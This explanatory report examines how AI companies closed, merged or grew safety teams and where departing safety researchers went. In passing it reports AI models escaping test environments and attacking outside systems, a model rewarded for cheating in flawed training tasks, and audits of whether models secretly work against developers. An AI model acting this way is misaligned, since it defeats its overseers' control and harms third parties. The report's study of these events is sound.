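| Mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 |

OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so only the first year is relevant. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI broke the promise on the most generous reading, but it may not have done so on the other two. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% would fall short of 5% a year if it refers to OpenAI's computing power in July 2023. If it refers to a total that had since doubled, 2% would equal 4% of the July 2023 total, which is close to 5%. OpenAI had also written that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counted towards the 20%.

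Still, few people who read the 2023 announcement would have expected the Superalignment team to get so little computing power in the first year. Researchers can't plan experiments around computing power that may arrive three years later, and the team no longer existed after May 2024, so it couldn't receive the rest.

The team's standing within the company seems to have mattered more than the wording. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and most of the staff rebelled until Altman returned. Sutskever never came back to work. Kahn's sources said the team had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Most thought the team's access got worse afterwards, but one said the shortage had existed from the start.

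Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI told the roughly 25 people who remained on the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and moving them into its wider research organisation. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike's criticisms by calling for a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In practice this meant putting more effort into testing models under development and less into theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. A Superalignment researcher could therefore have stayed in safety work but no longer been working on the problem OpenAI had hired them to solve.

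About 30 people at OpenAI had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. By August 2024 only about 16 remained, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). He described people giving up individually rather than leaving together, and said that some former Superalignment members had joined other teams where they could work on similar projects.

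If about 14 of the 30 had left OpenAI, at most 16, or 53%, could have been doing capabilities or product work there. The real share was lower, since some of the 16 were still working on safety. Resignations from OpenAI are much better documented than transfers within it. Kokotajlo's figures are rough, because the 30 included people who had never belonged to Superalignment, and he was a critic of the company who no longer worked there.

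Former employees also had a financial reason to say little. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back shares that employees had already earned if they criticised the company in public. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this power and was changing the paperwork. Before that change, someone who resigned after OpenAI moved them from alignment to a product would have risked a lot of money by complaining about the move.

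### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, its senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned after more than six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and he cited restrictions on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that other departments had absorbed his team. The team's size and its members' new jobs are not on public record. Brundage's reasons for leaving don't explain why OpenAI closed the team.

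Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge, to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, a company spokesperson described it as a support unit that explained this mission to employees and the public. This is not research or engineering, so despite the team's name, most of its work would fall outside AI safety as defined here. Its closure would be weak evidence that safety work is losing researchers, even if all the team's members had gone on to build products.

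The closure became public in early 2026, when Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. OpenAI called this a routine reorganisation in a fast-moving company. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, a spokesperson said that the members were doing similar work in different roles but did not disclose the roles. Outsiders can't check the claim without knowing what those roles are. Achiam, the chief futurist, left OpenAI later that year.

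### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that all its safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, left the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head while OpenAI looked for a successor. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the reorganisation was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

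A new reporting line changes who settles disputes, though it does not immediately change what anyone works on. When a safety project and a capabilities project need the same computing power, the same executive is now responsible for both. She might protect the safety project better than a separate safety chief could, because she controls more resources, or she might give priority to the next model. How she has decided such cases is not public.

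Besides Heidecke, OpenAI lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there and also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also relayed a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation. Senior staff in sales and operations left that summer too, so the timing alone doesn't show that the merger drove people out.

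### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

OpenAI created the Preparedness team in 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or by acting without human control. The team followed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company tracks such risks and which safeguards a dangerous model needs.

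In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI called the change "streamlining", according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological and cyber risks, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The news drew attention because the team was meant to anticipate events like the one weeks earlier, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

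OpenAI rejected the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW added this statement to its article and admitted it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

In both accounts, several senior people each look after one type of risk. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team, which depends on details that neither OpenAI nor the Financial Times has published. If the leaders and their staff spend most of their time on preparedness and work under one manager, OpenAI's description is fair. If they work in groups that build models and share a manager only much higher up, the Financial Times's account is closer to the truth.

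The change may also have been smaller than the headlines implied. In spring 2025, a spokesperson had already told Obsolete that OpenAI was distributing preparedness work across several teams, covering capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. Either the team had been partly dispersed for more than a year, or OpenAI had reunited it and then split it again.

OpenAI continued to assess these risks. In August the company slowed work on Astra, then its next major model, because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. In September it gave Astra the highest risk level in its framework for that ability, the first time it had done so for any model. As TNW pointed out, OpenAI has not disclosed who made the August decision, so it is unclear whether former Preparedness staff were responsible.

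### The people who led Preparedness

Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined OpenAI in 2023 and set up the team. In July 2024 the company told employees that he was taking a bigger role in its research organisation, working on reasoning. A person who had seen the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than his old one. Altman presented the move as a promotion of sorts and said publicly that Mądry was working on a new and very important research project, Kaur and Biswas reported for Reuters. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety-focused role with any power.

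Mądry's move is the clearest recorded case of someone leaving safety work for capabilities work at OpenAI. The company lists its reasoning team under "RL Capabilities", so he changed fields if researchers are classified by their team, though he may have studied safety questions in his new post. OpenAI's leaders reassigned him, and it is unclear whether he wanted to move. There is no sign that a rival's offer or a higher salary drew him away. His case therefore supports the claim that companies reassign safety staff, but offers little support for the claim that pay attracts them to capabilities work.

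Altman put Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng in charge of Preparedness, and Weng left the company that November. Quiñonero Candela stepped down in spring 2025. He announced on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a team building healthcare applications of AI, 11 years after he had last contributed code. OpenAI said he would probably stay involved in preparedness in some capacity. Building healthcare applications is product work, so this too was a move out of safety. But by his own account he wanted to return to hands-on work after many years as a manager, and he might have wanted that even if he had managed a team outside safety. According to SiliconANGLE, he moved again before the end of 2025, to lead OpenAI's recruiting. That job isn't safety, capabilities or product work, but it gives him some influence over how many people the company hires for each.

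After Quiñonero Candela stepped down, Preparedness had no dedicated permanent head until February 2026, when OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. TNW and Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* both give his name and former employer. In this case, competition for staff between two frontier labs filled a safety post. About five months later, after the reported split, Scandinaro moved to a narrower job studying the implications of AI that improves itself. The job sounds like safety work, since it concerns the consequences of such systems rather than how to build them, but OpenAI has published little about what he does.

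Mądry left OpenAI in May 2026, saying he wanted to concentrate on how AI could transform the economy. In October he announced he was coming back to work with Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) quoted his explanation that AI had since entered "a different regime" of progress, which made safety a central priority for him. Pachocki wrote that he had asked Mądry to return to help with questions about the pace of progress and how it should influence OpenAI's strategy. Neither gave a job title, as Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) noted, and advising on strategy may involve little research.

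Someone counting OpenAI's staff in 2025 would have recorded Mądry as a loss to capabilities. In May 2026 they would have recorded him as having left the company, and in December they would probably have recorded him as back in safety. A study that counted staff only once would have captured just one of these three moves in three years.

### How many people moved off safety work

The table sorts each team's members by what is publicly known about them. Some people may have moved even where the table lists "None known". The July merger is not included because it changed whom people reported to, and there is no list of the staff it affected.

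| Team | Left OpenAI | Said to be doing similar work | Known to have moved to capabilities or product work | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (about 25 people and two leaders) | Both leaders and an uncertain number of members | Some, according to Kokotajlo | None known | Later work of most members |
| AGI Readiness (size not public) | Brundage | None known | None known | Everyone else |
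| Mission Alignment (seven people) | Achiam, some months later | All of them, according to OpenAI | None known | Which teams they joined and what they do there |
| Preparedness (size not public) | Weng in 2024; Mądry in 2026, before returning | Scandinaro; the leaders for each type of risk | Mądry in 2024; Quiñonero Candela in 2025 | Other members |

Mądry and Quiñonero Candela both moved off Preparedness while the team was still open, so absorption did not cause either move. Their moves are the best evidence that OpenAI takes people off safety work, although most of the criticism has been about team closures. No named person is publicly known to have gone from a closed team to capabilities or product work.

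Outsiders would probably not have heard about a move from safety to capabilities work unless, like Mądry's, it involved a senior executive. OpenAI reassigned at least 32 people when it closed Superalignment and Mission Alignment, and the later work of nearly all of them is unknown.

The heads of Preparedness are also a poor guide to what happens to everyone else. Companies often move executives between unrelated departments for their management skills, and Quiñonero Candela's move to recruiting is consistent with this. A junior alignment researcher has less general experience to offer another department, but also less power to refuse a transfer.

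OpenAI could settle much of this without naming anyone by publishing how many members of each closed team were still working mainly on safety a year later. Measuring the closure's effect would also require an estimate of how many would have switched without it. For example, if 8 of the 25 Superalignment members had moved to capabilities work within a year, and 3 out of every 25 safety researchers at the company make such a move in an ordinary year, the closure would account for 5 of the 8 moves.

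OpenAI also closes teams unrelated to safety. In November 2026 it broke up its robotics team and moved the staff into its research and product groups, as Ryan reported in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. The company had concluded that its general models could handle robotics without a separate organisation, and Altman had been urging staff to give up "side quests" before a planned IPO. A general preference for fewer specialist teams could also explain some of what happened to the safety teams. But this policy might harm safety work more than robotics, because product managers have an obvious reason to fix a robot that can't pick up a cup and may have less obvious reasons to keep working on safety problems.

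### Embedded staff or a separate team

Some people who care about safety think OpenAI was right to mix its safety researchers with other staff. After the Superalignment team closed, several safety experts told The Information that isolating it might have been a problem all along, partly because separation can create an "us-versus-them" attitude. A researcher who works beside the people training a model can also spot dangerous behaviour early and suggest changing the training data while that is still easy. Someone who first sees the model a week before its release can do little more than recommend a delay or an extra filter.

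TNW made a similar argument about risk assessment. A central team may write warnings that nobody acts on, because its members are far from the engineers who could fix the fault. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason. Brockman defended the summer 2026 restructuring on these grounds. He said that more advanced technology needed more robust safeguards and that the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" (quoted in CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*).

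One argument for separate safety teams is that they protect time for research. An embedded safety researcher has divided duties of the kind Holmström and Milgrom described, and may spend the month before a launch fixing the product because the launch has a deadline and the safety study doesn't. If this happens over several launches, the study may never get done, even if nobody cancels it.

Independence is another reason to keep safety teams separate. Someone who judges whether a model is too dangerous to release should not depend for promotion on the manager who wants to release it. Embedded safety staff may also gradually adopt their colleagues' views. Kokotajlo told Goldman that majority opinion and people's incentives determine what counts as a reasonable view inside a company, and a safety researcher surrounded by capabilities staff will hear the majority opinion every day. Regulators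 and journalists also know whom to ask when something goes wrong if there is a named team.

Superalignment was a separate team with a famous leader and a public promise of resources, but it still could not get the computing power it wanted. Separation does little to protect a team that has to ask other managers for its budget. The team's trouble is not evidence for embedding safety researchers in other groups either, because the managers who refused its requests would also have decided what its members could do there.

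The right arrangement probably depends on the task. Developing safer ways to train models requires daily contact with the people who train them, so it suits safety researchers embedded in those teams. The people who decide whether a finished model has crossed a danger threshold need to be independent of those who want to sell it. A company can do both by spreading its safety researchers across many teams and leaving these decisions to a separate body.

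By 2025, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees whose leadership rotates every year, was judging which safeguards each model needed. A separate committee of the board makes recommendations on major safety decisions. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since September 2024, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave up his seat on it. But the membership of such bodies changes along with the teams. Five OpenAI executives and researchers served on the board's committee when it was formed in May 2024, and by spring 2025 only two of them were still in the same or similar jobs. At that time OpenAI had not published the names of the Safety Advisory Group's members, so outsiders could not check how many of them were also responsible for launching models.

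Employees have continued to complain since the merger. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led work on the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned and published an essay arguing that the company tends to fix safety problems only after they appear. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reported that he had considered staying to fight for change but found this nearly impossible at the company's pace. He spent most of his more than three years there under the earlier structure, so his criticism is not an assessment of the merger. If he is right about the pace, separate teams would have faced the same pressure.

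In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements to place outside assessors inside the company. They would come from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms for Apollo, which planned to send six people for four months. They would investigate whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice, and would publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

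Several safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was much less than the employee-like access Altman had promised in September. The assessors can't read the company's internal messages, and some can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time.

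Outside assessors do not depend on the managers whose models they examine for salaries or promotions, though some, like credit-rating analysts, may hope for a job at the company later. They cannot replace a permanent research team, because six people on a four-month visit can test existing safeguards but have little time to invent new ones. The agreements cover how models behave rather than how staff are assigned. If an employee told Apollo that a manager had moved her off safety work, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way.

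## What happened to safety teams at other AI developers

Like OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta have closed teams and moved many of the members elsewhere. But the Microsoft and Meta teams worked mainly on fairness and product ethics, such as checking a service for bias before its launch, while OpenAI's Superalignment and Preparedness teams worked on catastrophic risk. Google DeepMind's main team for catastrophic risk grew quickly in 2023 and 2024, and in 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved product and capabilities staff towards safety. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may resemble OpenAI, but most of the evidence comes from anonymous former employees.

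The team closures at Microsoft and Meta count as losses to the field under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, but not under a definition limited to catastrophes.

### Product-ethics teams at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members at its largest, in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In one of its last projects, the team warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written requests, could imitate an artist's style almost perfectly. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without this safeguard (*Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*). Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

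In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of its members elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, the vice-president in charge, told the team that top executives were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. He said the team's work would continue inside product teams. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting, which is much better evidence of a motive than a press statement. On 6 March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members as part of 10,000 job cuts.

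The transfers probably affected more people than the layoffs that made the news. If the team still had close to 30 members in October 2022, about 23 transferred out that month, three times as many as lost their jobs in March. What the transferred staff did next is unknown. Microsoft said that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for its AI principles, and it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules.

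By September 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft AI, had drafted a code of conduct meant to keep frontier models under human control, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). The number of people Microsoft employs to put such a code into practice is not public.

Meta closed two teams of this kind. In September 2022 it disbanded Responsible Innovation, a group of dozens of engineers, ethicists and others who looked for long-term harms from products such as Facebook and its virtual-reality headsets. GamesIndustry.biz reported in *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team* that the company said it preferred to assign teams to specific problems and expected most of the staff to stay in other jobs. Fortune (2022) linked the closure to cost-cutting after a fall in Meta's profits and share price.

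Meta's Responsible AI team lasted a little longer. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* described the team's job as reducing bias in the company's models and reported that an earlier reorganisation had placed it in a department building tools for nonprofits. TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* noted that Meta laid off some of the team's members in 2023. That November, Meta split up the rest. Most moved to the generative AI group, which makes chatbots and image tools, and some to AI infrastructure. Meta did not say how many people it moved.

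Meta told Reuters that it wanted its Responsible AI staff closer to the development of its main products, and that they would keep working to prevent harm from AI (*Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team*, 2023). Most of them would count as losses to product or capabilities work if classified by their new teams, but none would if classified by the stated aim of their work. It is unknown whether they were still doing responsible-AI work a year later or in late 2026.

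### Google's responsibility teams

Google dismissed Timnit Gebru in 2020, after a paper critical of large language models, and then Margaret Mitchell. Both had led its Ethical AI group. Google then put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI (*Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*). The work continued, but more people resigned, including Samy Bengio, a research manager whom the group regarded as an ally (BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*).

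In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind. It explained in *Building for our AI future* that it wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined Google's central Trust and Safety group, where the company said it was investing more in testing.

By September 2026 Google had decided to transfer DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people, to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

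This team is hard to classify as working on either product ethics or catastrophic risk. Its members assess the risks of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, as Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. The team has roughly two to three times as many people as DeepMind's specialist AGI safety team had in 2024.

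The transfer gave the team new managers, but there is no report that it took anyone off safety work. 0dev's *Google moves AI responsibility team out of DeepMind*, a brief secondary account, adds that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing power and that safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security would stay where they were. Leaving DeepMind could make the assessors more independent of the managers who want to release Gemini. But their new colleagues have to defend Google to governments, which creates a different pressure to play down risks. And if Google was right in 2024 that working close to the models helps, moving the team away from them is a disadvantage.

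### Growth at Google DeepMind

DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post from August 2024, the team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, so it nearly doubled. In the comments, a team member put its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on where one draws the boundaries, not counting colleagues who work on the safety of current products. This implies that the team had about 16 to 26 people at the start of 2023.

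These are net figures, so they don't show how many people left. A team of 20 that grew by 39% would reach about 28, whether it hired 8 people and lost none or hired 14 and lost 6 to capabilities teams. The figures also don't show whether safety grew as fast as the rest of DeepMind. Still, they are clear evidence that not every large developer was shrinking its catastrophic-risk staff when OpenAI closed Superalignment.

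The team did not share Superalignment's main complaint, a shortage of computing power, either. Rohin Shah (2025), one of its leaders, wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* that no current project was being held back by such a shortage. He estimated that a modest percentage increase in staff would help about ten times as much as the same percentage increase in computing power. He also said that members mostly choose their own topics, provided they can persuade him that a project could plausibly help. This makes it harder for a manager to move someone quietly onto product work. Shah had a reason to be positive in a recruitment post, but he conceded that more urgent business sometimes pushes AGI safety aside.

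The team's work has since moved closer to Google's products. According to Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because working on them took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future dangers. It now has a group that works with Gemini's developers to align current models. Shah and Farquhar expect these models to resemble the ones that will substantially speed up AI research, so the lessons should carry over.

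The group's stated aim is still to reduce catastrophic risk, and it chooses projects that it expects to apply to later systems. A sceptic could still see this as the drift towards product work that Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts. One test is whether Gemini's own teams would have done the same work anyway, and the answer probably differs from project to project.

Responsibility for extreme risks has also spread beyond the team. In 2024 its members did much of the work on Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, but by July 2026 many teams across Google shared that work. The number of people doing safety work at Google could therefore have risen even if the AGI safety team had stopped growing. Shah and Farquhar gave no new growth figure, but their companion post, *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, advertised jobs in every area of the team's research.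 Two researchers from the team announced in September that they had left, one of them for METR (DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’*, 2026).

### Reports about xAI

By February 2026 half of xAI's founders had left, including Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety efforts (Nolan 2026, *X-odus*). Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring intended to "improve speed of execution". Former employees told The Verge that staff had also become disillusioned with the company's approach to safety. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever" and that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Futurism's *Safety Last* reported that the same source called safety a "dead org" at xAI.

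Musk answered that "everyone's job is safety", which MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026) took as its title. This is an extreme version of the argument for embedding safety staff, since it leaves no specialists at all. It could work only if engineers had the time and authority to delay a release, and the former employees' accounts suggest they did not.

In June 2026 a former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him in September 2025 for raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He says he lost his job shortly before he was due to present safety issues to the company's leaders (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Even if the allegation is true, it would show that xAI punished a critic, not that it moved him to capabilities work.

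The number of safety specialists xAI employed before 2026 is unknown, as are the number it has now and where the others went. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, xAI gave up safety work, but it may not have reassigned many safety researchers because it may never have had many.

### Anthropic's transfer of product engineers

Anthropic moved far more people towards safety in 2026 than OpenAI is known to have moved away from it, though only for a few months. In early April, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen Anthropic's defences. Where necessary, this effort took priority over other work, including research. Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused most new features. Some researchers also moved from pretraining or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security.

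Anthropic described the transfer in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August. It said it made the transfer because its Mythos model had become valuable enough for well-resourced attackers to target, and because its staff were using AI agents on a scale that older security methods could not handle. A month before publication, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The transfer had begun more than three months before that disclosure, so it was not a response to the incidents.

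Only part of this was safety work. Stopping people from stealing a dangerous model clearly counts, as does stopping a model from escaping its test environment. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists security among its main goals, next to safeguards, alignment and policy. Keeping a service reliable is product work, and privacy counts as safety only under the broader definition.

Anthropic did not publish how many engineers went to each area. The table's figures of 50 engineers per area, all staying for three months, are assumptions for illustration.

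| What counts as safety work | Engineers | Work done, in person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Security only | 50 | 12.5 |
| Security and privacy | 100 | 25 |
| All three areas | 150 | 37.5 |

Even the most generous count equals less than one year's work by a permanent team of 40. That is still a lot of work, similar to what DeepMind's AGI safety team could do in a year at its 2024 size. But product engineers can improve access controls without being able to do alignment research, so the two kinds of work are not interchangeable.

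Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work. Most teams had met them by early summer, so most of the engineers had presumably gone back to products before the incidents became public. A count of safety staff would have included up to 150 extra people in May, but possibly almost none of them in September.

The researchers who left pretraining and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards are the clearest case of movement from capabilities to safety, because safeguards are safety work under any definition. Anthropic didn't say how many there were or how many stayed.

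Other capabilities staff did safety work without changing teams. In April Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, for about a month. It asked the people who had built them to find and repair faults, including ones that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Over 10% of the environments in use had problems. Repairing them is partly capabilities work, since a model learns less from a broken task. But the repairs probably mattered for safety too, because a test model that Anthropic trained on environments that allowed cheating would attack other computer systems in simulations.

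Anthropic has also expanded permanent safety teams. In 2025 it introduced a Safeguards Research Team and advertised for more scientists and engineers. Shah, who did not work at Anthropic, guessed in early 2025 that its safety staff was probably much larger than DeepMind's.

### What the changes followed

| Team or staff | Main concern | Change | People | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | Product ethics | Cut in 2022, closed in 2023 | About 30 at its peak | Competition, then cost-cutting |
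| Meta, Responsible Innovation | Product ethics | Closed in 2022 | Dozens | Cost-cutting |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Fairness | Cut, then split up in 2023 | Unknown | Possibly competition |
| Google, Ethical AI | Fairness | Reorganised in 2021 | Unknown | Leadership dispute |
| Google, AI responsibility | Both kinds of risk | Moved in 2026 | About 90 | Unknown |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | Catastrophic risk | Enlarged in 2023 and 2024 | 30 to 50 in 2024 | Management support, according to the team |
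| xAI, safety | Unclear | Reportedly dissolved by early 2026 | Unknown | Disputed |
| Anthropic, product engineers | Security, reliability and privacy | Moved temporarily in 2026 | About 150 | Growing security risks |

The evidence for competitive pressure is strongest at Microsoft, where a manager gave it as the reason for the transfers. Meta said it wanted to bring responsible-AI staff closer to its products, which is consistent with the same motive, but companies give this explanation so often that it is weak evidence.

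In 2026, after a summer of competitive pressure and leadership changes, Google moved its responsibility team to its global affairs department. Both are plausible causes of the move. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed two release dates, and Google's models trailed those of its American rivals, according to Fortune (2026). In August, Demis Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Google's chief executive (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Neither explains why Google chose the global affairs department.

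Competition alone cannot explain which teams closed, because Anthropic and DeepMind faced the same competition. Microsoft had a new product to launch and a team whose warnings could delay it. Anthropic had a model that thieves might want, so poor security threatened its business as well as the public. One guess, based on only a few cases, is that companies protect safety work more readily when a failure would hurt them directly. This would make fairness and long-term alignment research more likely to be cut than security work.

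The public record also distorts the comparison. Journalists report when a team closes but seldom when it gradually grows, while companies publicise growth, often when they are recruiting. A safety team that neither closed nor grew would get little coverage from either, even if half its members had moved to capabilities work.

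## Where departing safety researchers went and why they said they left

Twelve named people chose to leave frontier lab jobs that were clearly in safety between 2023 and early October 2026. Seven went to other safety work, one co-founded a company that builds AI products, and the next jobs of the other four are unknown. None of the twelve is known to have given pay as a reason. These cases may understate how often safety researchers leave for better offers, because a researcher who resigns in protest is much more likely to become known than one who quietly accepts a better offer.

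### Who counts

The count covers named people who left an employer and whose departure drew press coverage or a public statement. Their work had to be mainly safety research or engineering, or managing people who did it. Governance research counts if its main aim was to prevent serious harm from AI. The count excludes Mądry and Quiñonero Candela because they moved within OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman because they had spent most of their time there on capabilities.

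This section leaves out people whom a company dismissed, because they did not choose to leave. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). In autumn 2026, it also dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. They believe its stated reasons were a pretext for firing them over their safety advocacy (TheZvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*).

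Outsiders can't always tell a resignation from a dismissal. One source told Axios that colleagues saw the wave of senior departures from OpenAI in summer 2026 as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was among those who left, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI forced him out, so he stays in the count.

### People who left clear safety posts

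| Person | Former post | Left | Next post | Destination type | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, Superalignment | Early 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Lost faith in OpenAI's decisions |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance research | April 2024 | AI Futures Project | Safety nonprofit | Lost confidence in OpenAI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | Anthropic, alignment | Another lab's safety team | Products ahead of safety; too little computing power |
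| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, AGI readiness | October 2024 | Co-founded a nonprofit | Safety nonprofit | Limits on publishing, among others |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, research on dangerous capabilities | Late 2024 | Co-founded a nonprofit | Safety nonprofit | Alarm at the pace of AI development |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, vice-president of research and safety | November 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab | Capabilities or product company | Wanted something new after seven years |
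| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI, head of model policy research | Late 2025 | Anthropic, alignment | Another lab's safety team | None reported |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of Safeguards Research | February 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Pressure to set values aside |
| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, head of safety systems | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety team | August 2026 | METR | Safety nonprofit | Competition makes labs underinvest in safety |
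| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, AGI safety | August 2026 | METR | Safety nonprofit | High stakes; the world needs more time |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, head of safety reports | About 1 October 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | A careless company culture |

Both people who joined another lab left OpenAI for Anthropic and stayed in safety work. Vallone spent her last year at OpenAI studying how a model should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or mental distress. She now reports to Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

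Brundage and Adler co-founded a nonprofit that presses the labs to maintain high safety standards, as 莊 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再失一名元老*. Benton and Engels both joined METR in the same few weeks. These four and Kokotajlo all moved out of frontier labs, the opposite of what we would expect if researchers followed pay.

Weng's is the only known move to a capabilities or product company. That classification is based on her employer, Thinking Machines Lab, which builds AI models and tools for adapting them, rather than on her duties. She may have worked on safety there. A later report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement makes a move into capabilities work more likely.

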